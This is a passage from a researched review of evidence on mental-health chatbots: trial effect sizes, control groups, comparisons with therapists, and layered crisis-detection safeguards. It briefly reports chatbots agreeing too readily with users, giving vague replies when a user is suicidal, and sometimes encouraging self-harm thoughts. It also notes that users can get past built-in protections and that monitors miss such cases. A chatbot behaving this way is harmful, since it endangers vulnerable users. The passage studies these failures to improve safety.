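| Gong, Yao and colleagues | 29 | CBT chatbots, 16 of them rule-based | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* | 14 | Generative or partly generative, for any purpose | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 11 | "AI-driven" | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not pooled here |
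| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | CBT chatbots, 8 of them retrieval-based | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Meta-analysis in Yesil | 20 | Generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

The reviews pooled different kinds of chatbot, and their titles don't reliably show which kinds. Yuan and colleagues describe the chatbots as "AI-based", but eight of their ten trials tested programs that select prepared replies, and none tested Therabot or Limbic Care. The 2025 review includes both, along with trials in which ChatGPT explained knee surgery or anaesthesia to patients, trials of chatbots for practising English, and a trial of a 20-minute conversation with Replika. Its overall effect across all outcomes, 0.30, averages results for products that have little in common. Chatbots meant mainly for company or emotional support had an effect of about 0.77, and those meant for specific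 tasks had almost none.

The 2025 review also lists randomised trials of generative chatbots that predate Therabot's, including a 2022 trial of XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot for students with depressive symptoms. This casts some doubt on the claim in VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) that Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial.

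Differences between participants probably explain much of the disagreement over anxiety. Gong, Yao and colleagues only accepted trials whose participants had at least mild symptoms at the start. They name two trials that did not meet this criterion, one with women around childbirth in the United States and one in Malawi, and warn that including people below that threshold can hide a real benefit. Yuan and colleagues included both trials, classing the American women as clinically diagnosed and the Malawians as having mild symptoms. The two trials supply 639 of the 1,161 people in Yuan and colleagues' anxiety analysis, so more than half of their evidence on anxiety depends on which team classified the participants correctly.

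The teams also calculated effect sizes differently. Yuan and colleagues divided the difference between groups' scores at the end of treatment by the standard deviation of those scores. Gong, Yao and colleagues compared changes since the start, and apparently divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Where a trial did not report that figure for depression, they estimated it by assuming a correlation of 0.85 between first and last scores. People who start with high scores tend to finish with fairly high ones, so changes vary less than scores do. With a correlation of 0.85, if the standard deviation of scores is 5, the standard deviation of changes is about 2.7, and a 2-point advantage becomes an effect size of 0.73 instead of 0.4. The difference in method may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.55 and the lower estimates.

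Small trials also seem to push the averages up. Yuan and colleagues report an effect on depression of 0.25 for retrieval-based chatbots and 0.27 for generative ones, but 0.40 for all of them together. The combined figure would normally fall between the other two. The team probably gave large trials more weight in the subgroups than in the total, which would mean the large trials found less benefit. Their check for missing studies was consistent with this, though ten trials are too few to be sure.

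The estimate of 0.21 is the most relevant to a health service considering an LLM chatbot, because it comes from the largest set of generative trials. However, a stricter calculation widened the confidence interval enough to include no effect, and the reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only 2 at low risk. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, one standard deviation on the PHQ-9 was about 5.7 points, so an effect of 0.21 is about 1.2 points and an effect of 0.55 is about 3.1 points. Some people could still have improved a lot even if the average effect was 1.2 points.

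The averages are all poor predictors of the results a particular service would get. In Gong, Yao and colleagues' review, the prediction interval for depression runs from a large benefit (1.23) to a slight disadvantage (0.13), and Yuan and colleagues' interval also includes no effect. Benefits also seem to shrink with time. Gong, Yao and colleagues pooled trials with later follow-up and found an effect of 0.32 on depression (nine trials) and 0.19 on anxiety (eight trials), though the anxiety result could be due to chance.

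### What the comparison group changes

Kuta and colleagues' trial shows most directly how much the effect size depends on the comparison group. The same answers from ChatMind users give an effect size of 0.47 when compared with those of people who only completed questionnaires, and 0.03 when compared with those of people who used ChatGPT. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found a similar pattern. Chatbots had an effect of 0.41 on depression in trials with weak controls or none. In the two comparisons with another conversational program, they did slightly worse, though with a very wide margin of error.

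Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist can exaggerate the chatbot's benefit, because people on a waitlist may improve less than they otherwise would. They may put off looking for other help or be disappointed not to get the app they signed up for. If this keeps the control group's symptom scores a point higher than they would otherwise be, the trial overstates the chatbot's benefit by a point.

Expectation can also affect the results of the other group, the people given the chatbot. In a drug trial, a dummy pill stops patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, but people always know whether they have been talking to a chatbot. They also rate their own symptoms, so someone who likes the app and hopes it works may report a symptom on "several days" instead of "more than half the days". Kuta and colleagues' participants already viewed AI very favourably before they began. Druart, Faria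 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* that LLM chatbots may raise expectations more than older apps because they adapt to the user and seem to care.

A fairer control would match the chatbot in everything except the supposed active ingredient. Druart and colleagues suggest that it may need the same look, the same notifications and a similar amount of conversation. Such a control is difficult to design because nobody is sure what the active ingredient is. If people improve because something answers them kindly at 2 a.m., a friendly dummy chatbot would help them too. The trial would then seem to show that the real chatbot did nothing, even though the result would show only that the CBT exercises added no benefit beyond that of the kind replies.

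For depression, the meta-analyses do not show larger effects against waitlists than against active controls, although we would expect them to for the reasons above. Gong, Yao and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues found 0.53 against books and 0.19 against waitlists. The 2025 review found no clear difference.

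This makes it hard to dismiss every waitlist result as inflated. But these comparisons are between different trials, which differ in more than their controls. Four of the five book trials in Yuan and colleagues' review recruited students or other young people, and young people benefited more in general. "Active" is also a loose label, which Gong, Yao and colleagues apply to rival treatments, usual care and controls that only occupy people's attention. If students hardly open an e-book, it is close to a waitlist even though it is classed as an active control. Limbic Care's workbook contained the same therapy as the app, and Kuta and colleagues compared all three of their groups within one trial, so both trials give better evidence on this point than the pooled subgroups do.

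### Whom the trials leave out, and what they say about harm

The Limbic Care trial excluded people who said they were at risk of self-harm, and the ChatMind trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Researchers reasonably don't want to leave someone in danger alone with an untested program. But a health service could not apply the results to the people excluded, some of whom will use the product once it is available.

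The exclusions could raise or lower the measured benefit. People with severe depression have more room to improve, so a trial without them may underestimate what a chatbot can do. But they may also be too ill to keep up with exercises, in which case the trial would overestimate it. The exclusions also make any chatbot look safer, because they remove the people most likely to come to harm.

McFadyen and colleagues looked for harm more carefully than most. Every week they asked participants about adverse events, meaning any new physical or mental health problem whatever its cause, including falls and stress at work. In the app group, 37% reported at least one, as did 38% of the workbook group. The app group's figure would be alarming without the workbook group's, which is why a trial needs a comparison group to judge harm as well as benefit.

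The team found no serious adverse events directly related to the app. With 322 users, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100. This limit applies only to people like those in the trial, who had said at the start that they were not at risk. Kuta and colleagues report no adverse events at all, but more than a third of their participants did not answer the final survey, and anyone upset by a chatbot might well be among them.

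Yesil notes that the 20 generative AI trials reported little about safety and rarely followed participants beyond three months. In the trial with new parents, people who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety scores, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had made them anxious or whether anxious people had more questions for it.

### The case for waitlist trials

Despite these weaknesses, a waitlist is a reasonable control for a first trial. Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Most of those patients would otherwise go without care, so it matters to them whether a chatbot is better than nothing. A waitlist trial comes close to testing this, although waiting inside a study is not quite the same as having no care. Everyone in the trial also gets the treatment eventually, which makes the design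 easier to justify to people who are unwell.

Waitlist trials also need fewer participants, because they tend to produce larger differences, which are easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, researchers need about 64 people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, which is more likely against a good active control, they need nearly 400 in each. It would be wasteful to recruit 800 people before a smaller study had shown that the chatbot has any effect, or that patients can use it without obvious harm.

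This defence was stronger when the alternative was no help at all. Now someone on a waitlist can open ChatGPT the same evening, and researchers can do little more than ask them not to, as Kuta and colleagues did. In the Limbic Care trial, 12 people in the workbook group found and used the app on their own. If many people on a waitlist do the same, the trial will underestimate the chatbot's effect compared with no help. It will also be of little help to a health service deciding whether to pay for a therapy chatbot when its patients already have a free general-purpose one.

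The trial by Kuta and colleagues had 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT. To detect an effect of 0.2 between the two, a new trial with the same dropout rate would need to start with more than 600 people in each group.

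## How does talking to a chatbot differ from treatment by a clinician?

None of the trials of Therabot, Limbic Care and ChatMind provided a therapist for a comparison group, so they don't show how a chatbot compares with ordinary care. The comparison is difficult partly because conversation is only one part of treatment. A patient who sees a clinician for depression also gets an assessment, a plan, tasks to do at home and someone who is accountable if things go wrong.

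### What treatment contains besides conversation

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) describes group CBT in NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. Patients usually have an assessment and then six group sessions. They do exercises between sessions and fill in symptom questionnaires during treatment so the clinician can see whether it is working. Treatment varies, but most courses include the parts in this table.

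| Part of treatment | What a clinician does | What a chatbot supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Takes a history, considers other causes and names the problem | In part: can suggest a condition from what the user types |
| Shared plan | Agrees goals with the patient and revises them if progress stalls | In part: more common in purpose-built chatbots |
| Homework and review | Sets tasks and asks next time how they went | In part: can set tasks and send reminders, but the user may not return |
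| Memory across sessions | Keeps notes and gets to know the patient | In part: varies with the product and its settings |
| Observation | Notices expression, tone, movement and missed appointments | Mostly lacking in text chat |
| Drugs and physical illness | Checks medicines and symptoms, and arranges tests or a referral | In part: gives information but cannot examine anyone |
| Supervision | Discusses cases with senior colleagues | In part: some companies monitor conversations |
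| Duty to act | Must respond when a patient is in serious danger | Lacking: a program has no licence and no legal duties |

The table describes good care, which patients don't always get. Few clinicians provide all of it themselves, and most psychologists rely on a doctor to prescribe drugs, but they can usually refer the patient to someone who provides the rest. If a patient is tired and low because of an underactive thyroid, a doctor can find out with a blood test. A chatbot may be able to list more causes of tiredness than a therapist, but it has only the user's description, and the user still has to arrange the test.

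Some symptoms show in a person's words. Johnson's examples are disorganised speech in psychosis and increased talkativeness in mania. A text chatbot might pick up either, but it cannot see that someone has lost weight or moves unusually slowly. Chatbots have made clearer progress on memory. Earlier reviews criticised models for performing inconsistently over long exchanges because they could hold little text, but Johnson notes that newer models hold much more.

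Patients rarely see their clinician's supervision, so it is easy to overlook. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* describes how the Beck Initiative, a CBT training programme, checked its trainees. Experts rated recorded sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, whose 11 items cover general skill, the structure of the session and the choice of CBT methods. By the end of training, each trainee had to score at least 40 out of 66 in a session with one of their own clients. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is monitoring by its maker. For example, Limbic runs automatic safety checks on Limbic Care's conversations, and its research team monitors them. This may catch a bad reply, but it doesn't put anyone in charge of a particular patient's progress.

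A licensed therapist is in charge of a patient's treatment. In many places, the law or professional rules require therapists to act when a patient is in serious danger, though the details vary. A therapist who does nothing may lose their licence.

### Therapists and chatbots on the same cases

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same two scripts to 17 licensed therapists and a set of chatbots. In one, a person is torn between a girlfriend and their family. In the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety, and then suicidal thoughts. The therapists typed their own answers, then read those of ChatGPT (GPT-4), Pi and Replika, in the versions available on 1 May 2024, without knowing which chatbot was which.

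The therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for the chatbots. The chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 compared with 3.0) and offered reassurance more often (1.6 times compared with 0.2). They also wrote more, about 1,415 words compared with the therapists' 393.

The therapists liked much of what they read, especially the chatbots' empathy and reflection of the person's feelings. They mainly objected that the advice came too early and was too generic. One compared Replika to a trainee so keen to help that they tell clients what to do. The same therapist said that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advice to reason with him could make a client give up on the conversation. Half of the therapists also disliked that the chatbots used the term "social anxiety" after only two messages, because a user could mistake it for a diagnosis.

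In the suicide script, the therapists dropped their usual restraint and wanted to ask directly about intent and plans, and to tell the person what to do next. The chatbots had been giving instructions all along but became vague when the person needed them. Only three of the seven chatbots tested gave a specific number to call, and two of those gave it two messages late. Scholich and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for such conversations.

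The study's method has two weaknesses. The next line of the script was the same whatever the therapist or chatbot had written, so good questions went unanswered and bad advice had no harmful effect. Therapists also judged the chatbots' answers, but nobody judged the therapists' answers in the same way.

A second comparison used live conversation. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues had an experienced psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each hold a 45-minute typed session with a person playing a patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, without being told that one therapist was a program. Forty-three percent rated the psychiatrist very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. More than half thought the psychiatrist had set an agenda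 that suited the patient's problems, compared with 28% for ChatGPT, which also asked too few questions. However, 7% of raters found the psychiatrist's session too rigid.

This is weak evidence about therapists and chatbots in general, because it rests on one psychiatrist and one session each. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus Human-Delivered Text-Based Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (2025) also reports that the survey went to 208 people, so almost two thirds did not complete it. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Acevedo and colleagues expected that more advanced models might do better. On the other hand, the psychiatrist could communicate only by text, without seeing or hearing the patient, which probably narrowed the gap between the two.

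In other studies the raters preferred the chatbot. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, a panel rated replies that ChatGPT and therapists had written to short descriptions of couples' problems. The panel scored them on the "common factors" of therapy, which are qualities such as empathy that seem to help whatever the method. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. The gap is only 1.6 points, but the effect size is very large, at 1.63, mainly because the average scores varied so little. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Therapists* reports that the panel struggled to tell the two kinds of reply apart, and that ChatGPT's were generally longer and more detailed, which may have raised their ratings.

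These results conflict less than they seem to, because the panel judged single replies, and a long, warm, detailed reply does well on that test. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study read whole exchanges, in which the chatbot gave one such reply after another but gathered little information about the person.

### Why one good reply says little about a course of therapy

Suppose a man with depression writes that he was exhausted and cancelled dinner with friends. Most raters would like a reply that sympathises and tells him that rest matters. That may be good advice in the first week, but if he has cancelled every week for a month, resting has become his way of avoiding people, and the same reply encourages him to stay at home. A rater who sees only one message and one reply cannot tell which is happening.

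The chance of a mistake also grows over a session. If 98% of a chatbot's replies are sound and a session contains 40 replies, about 45% of sessions will have no poor replies, assuming mistakes are independent. Many poor replies do no harm, and therapists make mistakes too. Over a course of treatment, the important thing is whether anyone notices and corrects the mistakes.

Research has concentrated on the quality of chatbots' individual answers, an easier test than conducting a whole session or reducing people's problems. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, note that LLMs seem to beat human counsellors at writing a single empathetic response, but that few researchers have studied how they behave over a session. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care* covers 29 studies of ChatGPT in counselling. Thirteen examined the quality of its answers, with mixed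 results overall, and only four tested whether it reduced people's problems. Two of those four found it did better than the control condition.

How well a chatbot structures a therapy session seems to depend heavily on its instructions and training. *TherapyGym* (2026) compares a model's replies before and after extra training in CBT. Before the training, the model was reassuring and empathetic, but it often failed to set an agenda, ask about the thoughts behind a feeling or give concrete homework. Iftikhar and colleagues studied an LLM that peer counsellors had prompted to deliver a CBT session. According to Scholich and colleagues' summary, the LLM kept to CBT more closely than the human peer counsellors, who tended to drift from it. Someone who starts telling ChatGPT about a bad week has not instructed it to deliver CBT.

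### How faithfully can a chatbot deliver behavioural activation?

Psychotherapy researchers use fidelity scales to check whether therapists follow a treatment manual. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) applied one to a chatbot they had built on GPT-4o.

Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression. People who are depressed tend to stop doing things, which leaves them with fewer experiences that could lift their mood, so they feel worse and do even less. The treatment tries to reverse this by having them plan worthwhile activities and carry them out even when they don't feel like it. The chatbot covered it in one session with seven phases. For a student who has stopped seeing friends, they might go like this:

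1. Introduction: the chatbot explains what it does and asks about the student's mood.
2. Psychoeducation: it explains how withdrawal and low mood feed each other.
3. Finding activities: the student remembers enjoying swimming.
4. Planning: they settle on Thursday at five, at the pool near the university.
5. Problem solving: the student expects to be too tired, so they agree on ten minutes in the water as a minimum.
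6. Positive reinforcement: the chatbot explains why rewards help people keep going, and the student picks one for afterwards.
7. Closing: it goes over the plan and asks the student to note their mood before and after swimming.

A therapist would normally begin the next session by asking about the swim. If the student didn't go, the reason often shows what to work on. A single session doesn't include this follow-up.

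Kuhlmeier and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients too, using case descriptions of people aged 14 to 29. Ten clinicians (two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees) rated the 48 German-language sessions on 14 components from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The overall average was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 components averaged at least 3. The chatbot scored highest on assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It scored lowest on explaining positive reinforcement (2.92), which was satisfactory in only 27 of the 48 sessions, and on encouraging users to track how activities affect their mood (3.02).

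The clinicians' comments suggest that the chatbot followed the steps well but used little judgement in carrying them out. For instance, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether more sleep was a good idea for that person. In the two worst sessions, the simulated patient led the conversation away from the plan. One asked general questions about motivation and stress, and the other kept asking what to do if the advice didn't help. The chatbot answered each question and never really returned to the plan. Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that all 48 sessions completed the seven phases, but they established this by searching the transcripts for markers that the chatbot inserted. The markers show that the chatbot reached each phase but give little indication of how well it covered it.

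Developers can fix some of these faults by rewriting the instructions, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues propose a rule for steering users back to the plan. But tighter instructions can make the conversation feel less natural and weaken rapport. In early tests, a freer style of conversation made the chatbot stray from the treatment, so the team made it follow the phases in a fixed order. The finished version was rated lower for natural flow (4.25) and rapport (4.12) than for clarity (5.56).

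The chatbot's scores would probably be lower with real patients. The clinicians rated the simulated patients' difficulty at only 1.23 out of 6 and said that real patients often can't think of any enjoyable activity at first. The near-perfect safety rating of 5.90 doesn't show how the chatbot would handle a crisis, because no simulated patient mentioned suicidal thoughts and the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. No therapist delivered the same session for comparison. One clinician rated each session, and when another therapist rated 18 of them again, agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Expert raters of human therapists in the Beck Initiative reached a similar level of agreement, 0.61.

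### What an alliance score means when one party is a program

Therapists and researchers put great weight on the therapeutic alliance, which is the patient's bond with the therapist and their agreement on the goals of treatment. With human therapists, a stronger alliance is associated with better results. Bucher notes that patients form a similar alliance with therapists they meet only online.

Users report something like a therapeutic alliance with chatbots. Hudon and colleagues cite a study in which users of Wysa, a purpose-built chatbot, gave alliance scores comparable to those in earlier studies of human therapists, though the studies involved different people and circumstances. If users who dislike an app delete it within days, those who remain to be surveyed will report a strong alliance. Bucher, looking at self-guided apps more broadly, concludes that they usually create a weaker bond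 than therapists do.

Hudon and colleagues describe two experiments on how people are affected by what they believe they are talking to. In one, people who disclosed their feelings benefited about equally whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or to a person. In the other, participants reported an alliance with a coach they believed to be an AI, but professional human coaches were writing the replies. People can evidently feel an alliance with something they believe is a machine, but the second experiment cannot show that replies from a real machine would have produced one.

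Alliance questionnaires may not measure the same thing for a chatbot as they do for a therapist. They typically ask whether the therapist likes and respects the patient, and whether the two agree on goals. A patient who says her therapist cares about her is making a claim about another person, and it could be wrong. A Wysa user who gives the same answer may mean that the replies sound kind, or may be answering as if the program were a person. Agreement on goals is also ambiguous, because a chatbot that goes along with whatever the user wants will score well on it.

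Chatbot users and therapy patients can have equal average alliance scores without the scores measuring the same thing. To show that the scores are comparable, researchers would have to check that the questionnaire items relate to one another in the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance, and that a high early score predicts later improvement. Until then, an alliance score for a chatbot is best read as a measure of how users feel about it. That still matters, because people who like an app are more likely to keep using it.

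### Chatbots between sessions and during a wait

Many of the gaps in the first table matter less if the patient also has a clinician. The clinician can diagnose, plan and take responsibility, while the chatbot helps when no clinician is available.

Habicht and colleagues tested this arrangement in five NHS Talking Therapies services, with groups that started between October 2023 and January 2024. Clinicians ran CBT groups as usual and offered every patient the Limbic Care app, then based on GPT-4, for exercises between sessions. Of 244 patients, 150 used the app and 94 used ordinary worksheets. The app users attended about 1.7 more sessions, their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and their recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher. Recovery meant starting above the service's cut-off for depression or anxiety and finishing below it. A one-point drop in score can be enough to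 meet this definition, but the gap was still 21 percentage points when the researchers also required a clear improvement in symptoms.

These are large differences, but patients chose their own group, and those who tried the app may have been more motivated for therapy. The researchers adjusted for symptoms at the start, gender and sexual orientation, but not for motivation. Timing could also bias the comparison, because clinicians offered the app at the first session, and anyone who left soon afterwards had little chance to start using it and would probably count as a worksheet patient. Patients who completed more exercises in the app also did better, but motivation and timing could explain that too. Use of the app fell quickly, from 79% of its users in the first week to 19% in the sixth.

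Most of the researchers work for Limbic. In the randomised trial of the same app, people given the app used it much more than others used a workbook, but both groups improved about equally, which suggests that self-selection explains at least part of the NHS result. However, participants in the trial, unlike those in the NHS study, had no therapist to set the exercises and ask about them afterwards. To find out whether combining the app with a therapist works, a service could randomly assign whole therapy groups to the app or to worksheets.

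Chatbots could also help people who are waiting for treatment. Patients in the NHS study waited about 35 days on average. The randomised trial is closer to this situation, and suggests that someone on a waiting list would use a chatbot more than a workbook but would not necessarily feel better for it. Waiting lists also include people at risk of self-harm, whom the trial excluded, so a service would need a plan for them.

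A chatbot can also help without talking to the patient. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, point out that internet CBT could reach more people if therapists spent less time reading patients' messages and drafting replies. An LLM could write the first draft, and the therapist would correct it and be responsible for what the patient receives.

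### What clinicians want from a chatbot, and what worries them

Liljedahl and colleagues asked 17 Swedish psychologists how a chatbot might fit into dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for borderline personality disorder. People with this disorder often have intense, unstable relationships and a high risk of self-harm and suicide. DBT is one of the more comprehensive treatments, combining individual therapy, group training in skills for coping with distress, phone coaching between sessions, and regular meetings where therapists support one another.

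The psychologists most wanted help with phone coaching. A patient who has just failed an exam and feels a strong urge to self-harm, for example, can ring the therapist, who acknowledges the distress and works out a plan for the evening. This coaching is among the hardest parts of DBT to provide, and many services leave it out. Several psychologists noted that patients often need it at night, when therapists are unavailable, and that some patients won't ring because they don't want to be a burden. A chatbot could explain a skill or a complicated homework task as many times as the patient needed without getting tired.

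The same availability also worried the psychologists. A call for help during a crisis is a skilful step for a patient who cannot yet cope alone. Later in treatment, a similar call may be a request for reassurance that keeps the patient from learning that they can cope. A therapist who knows the patient tries to tell the two apart and responds differently to each. The psychologists doubted that a chatbot could do this, particularly because chatbots tend to agree with the user. Some also feared that a patient who chatted for hours a day would come to trust the chatbot more than the therapist.

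Nobody tried a chatbot as part of the study, and 4 of the 17 participants never used AI chatbots. The interviews therefore describe expectations about a product that does not yet exist in Swedish public DBT. The first author is a DBT psychologist who is developing one. The interviews are still useful for deciding how to introduce a chatbot. Some psychologists would wait to introduce one until the patient and therapist had built trust, and several wanted suicide assessments to stay with a person who knows the patient.

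## How are chatbots built to detect danger and pass a person to human help?

Purpose-built chatbots that have a crisis procedure usually scan users' messages for signs of danger and respond with a helpline number. Few have a person monitoring the conversations, and displaying a number does not show whether the user called it. But many people talk to chatbots when no clinician is available, so the software has to at least detect the danger.

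### From a first sign to a human being

Passing someone to human help takes six steps: noticing a sign of risk, asking about it, judging how serious it is, replying, offering a way to get help, and confirming that a person has taken over. The sign might be a message such as "They'd all be better off without me" from a user who has been describing a bad month at work.

A clinician would probably notice this. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, explain that feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from others can together lead to a desire for suicide. Clinicians also consider recent stress, isolation and, above all, past behaviour, since earlier suicide attempts and self-injury are the best predictors of later risk. Software has to work mainly from the words of the message, which a classifier (a program that sorts text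 into categories) might label "safe" or "self-harm risk". Most AI systems have no access to the user's history, so the message would get the same label whether or not the user attempted suicide last year.

The user may only mean that the office would run better with someone else in the job. A clinician would ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. A chatbot can ask too, if its developers built in that step, but some systems give a helpline number as soon as they detect possible danger, without asking.

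Many clinicians judge severity with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them common terms for levels of risk. Software typically produces a category or a score. Neither the scale nor the software can predict what a particular person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Risk can also rise and fall within one conversation, so a judgement based on a single message soon goes out of date.

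The clinician's reply should keep the person talking while they work out the next step together, such as a safety plan for the evening or an urgent appointment. People without clinical training can learn a shorter version called QPR (question, persuade, refer). They ask the person about suicide, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots could do this.

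The last step, passing the person to human help, is the hardest for software. A clinician can introduce the patient to whoever takes over, and has a duty of care until the handover. If a chatbot shows a helpline number and the user closes the app, its records don't show whether the user called.

### What the layers do

Developers usually combine several safeguards, because none is reliable alone.

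| Layer | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Steer the LLM towards careful replies and away from dangerous ones | The LLM may not follow them every time |
| Risk classifier | Labels each incoming message before the LLM answers | It may miss indirect wording or react to a joke |
| Reply filter | Checks the LLM's answer before the user sees it | A polite answer can pass even if it ignores a warning sign |
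| Fixed crisis text | Replaces the LLM's answer with wording that staff wrote in advance | It can seem abrupt and takes no account of what the user said |
| Blocking | Stops the user from continuing | The user may have nobody else to talk to |
| Human review | Has a person read flagged conversations | It is slow, expensive and intrusive |

The generative version of Woebot had most of these layers. Its maker, Woebot Health, tested it against a rule-based version in a two-week trial with 160 adults in October 2023. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes how a classifier checked everything users typed for concerning language. Flagged messages never reached the LLM, and the app offered the user a list of helplines. Other messages went to an older OpenAI model, usually text-davinci-003, with instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. Microsoft's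 content filter screened both the request and the reply, and a last check looked for banned words.

After the trial, the team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke its rules. This is good evidence that the layers controlled what the LLM wrote, but it doesn't show that the classifier caught people at risk. A reply that did not address a hint of suicide would still have passed if it contained no diagnosis, advice, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question.

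The team also defined concerning language narrowly, as clear intent to harm oneself or others or a reference to recent action, so a message such as "They'd all be better off without me" would not count. The classifier still flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the people using the generative version, although the trial had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many of these flags were correct.

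Clare, a CBT-based chatbot that people can phone or text, uses a filter to check both the user's words and its own replies, according to Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*. If the filter detects suicidality or severe distress, Clare refers the user to a hotline and blocks further use. The developers deliberately made the filter oversensitive, and human moderators review what it flags.

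*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), a later paper about the same users, suggests a smaller role for humans. It reports that no clinician monitored conversations as they happened. Two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week, which helps developers find faults but can be days too late for someone in crisis. The paper adds that Clare may ask clarifying questions before it refers someone. The team did not measure how often the system missed a risk or raised a false alarm.

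Blocking stops a program from continuing a conversation it may handle badly. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off in a crisis can amount to abandoning them, which may itself harm them. The Clare studies can't settle this, because the researchers left people who reported suicidality out of their follow-up analyses.

Software can also do some of the reviewing. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, argue that a chatbot should not be its own safety monitor, since users can sometimes get past its built-in protections. They used GPT-5-chat as a separate monitor that reads whole conversations, and tested it on 100 conversations written by clinicians. It found every conversation where the user showed signs of self-harm, but only 74% of those where the chatbot encouraged thoughts of self-harm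 or responded to them badly. An inadequate reply may be harder to detect than a user's distress, because the fault is often something the reply leaves out.

### Which safeguards do purpose-built chatbots have?

Olisaeloka and colleagues looked for safeguards in 21 studies of purpose-built generative chatbots from 11 countries, in a search they last updated in July 2025. Twelve of the chatbots had extra training on selected text, such as counselling transcripts, and nine relied on carefully written instructions, sometimes in addition to the training. Such training and instructions make a bad reply less likely, but they don't alert anyone. A smaller group added classifiers, filters or fixed rules to the LLM. In one, a message about suicide or self-harm bypassed ChatGPT and triggered a prepared reply with crisis lines.

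Human oversight was much rarer, and most studies reported nobody monitoring conversations while people used the chatbot. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, but the reviewers doubt this would be practical on a large scale. They suggest having software sort the conversations so that staff read only those with signs of higher risk.

Crisis procedures varied between chatbots. Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, linked its suicide-risk classifier to a defined procedure, while several other studies reported only general advice to seek help in an emergency. HopeBot, a depression screener built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, relied only on instructions. When researchers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it gave generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

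Only two of the 21 studies, the trials of Woebot and Therabot, formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what would count as one for a generative chatbot. A lack of reported harm in the other studies is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred. Five studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so their crisis procedures may rarely have been needed.

The reviewers conclude that chatbots with several layers of safeguards did better than those that relied mainly on instructions. This is plausible, but the studies tested different products on different people, and some of the best-protected chatbots also had staff monitoring them. Campellone and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by removing safeguards one at a time to see what each contributes. Information about commercial products may also be incomplete, because their makers don't always publish how their safeguards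 work.

### When does a second layer help?

A second layer of detection helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose 1,000 conversations involve a real risk, and each of two detectors catches 90% of them. The first misses 100. If the second makes its errors independently, it catches 90 of those, and the system misses only 10, or 1%. But if both were trained on explicit statements and miss the same indirect phrases, the second adds nothing, and the system still misses 100, or 10%. A developer who reports only each layer's detection rate therefore leaves out how often both fail together, which determines how many risks the system misses.

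This calculation assumes that either detector can raise the alarm alone. Some systems instead use the second detector to confirm alarms from the first. That removes false alarms, but it can also reject real cases, and it can't recover any that the first detector missed. If the first catches 95% of real cases and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

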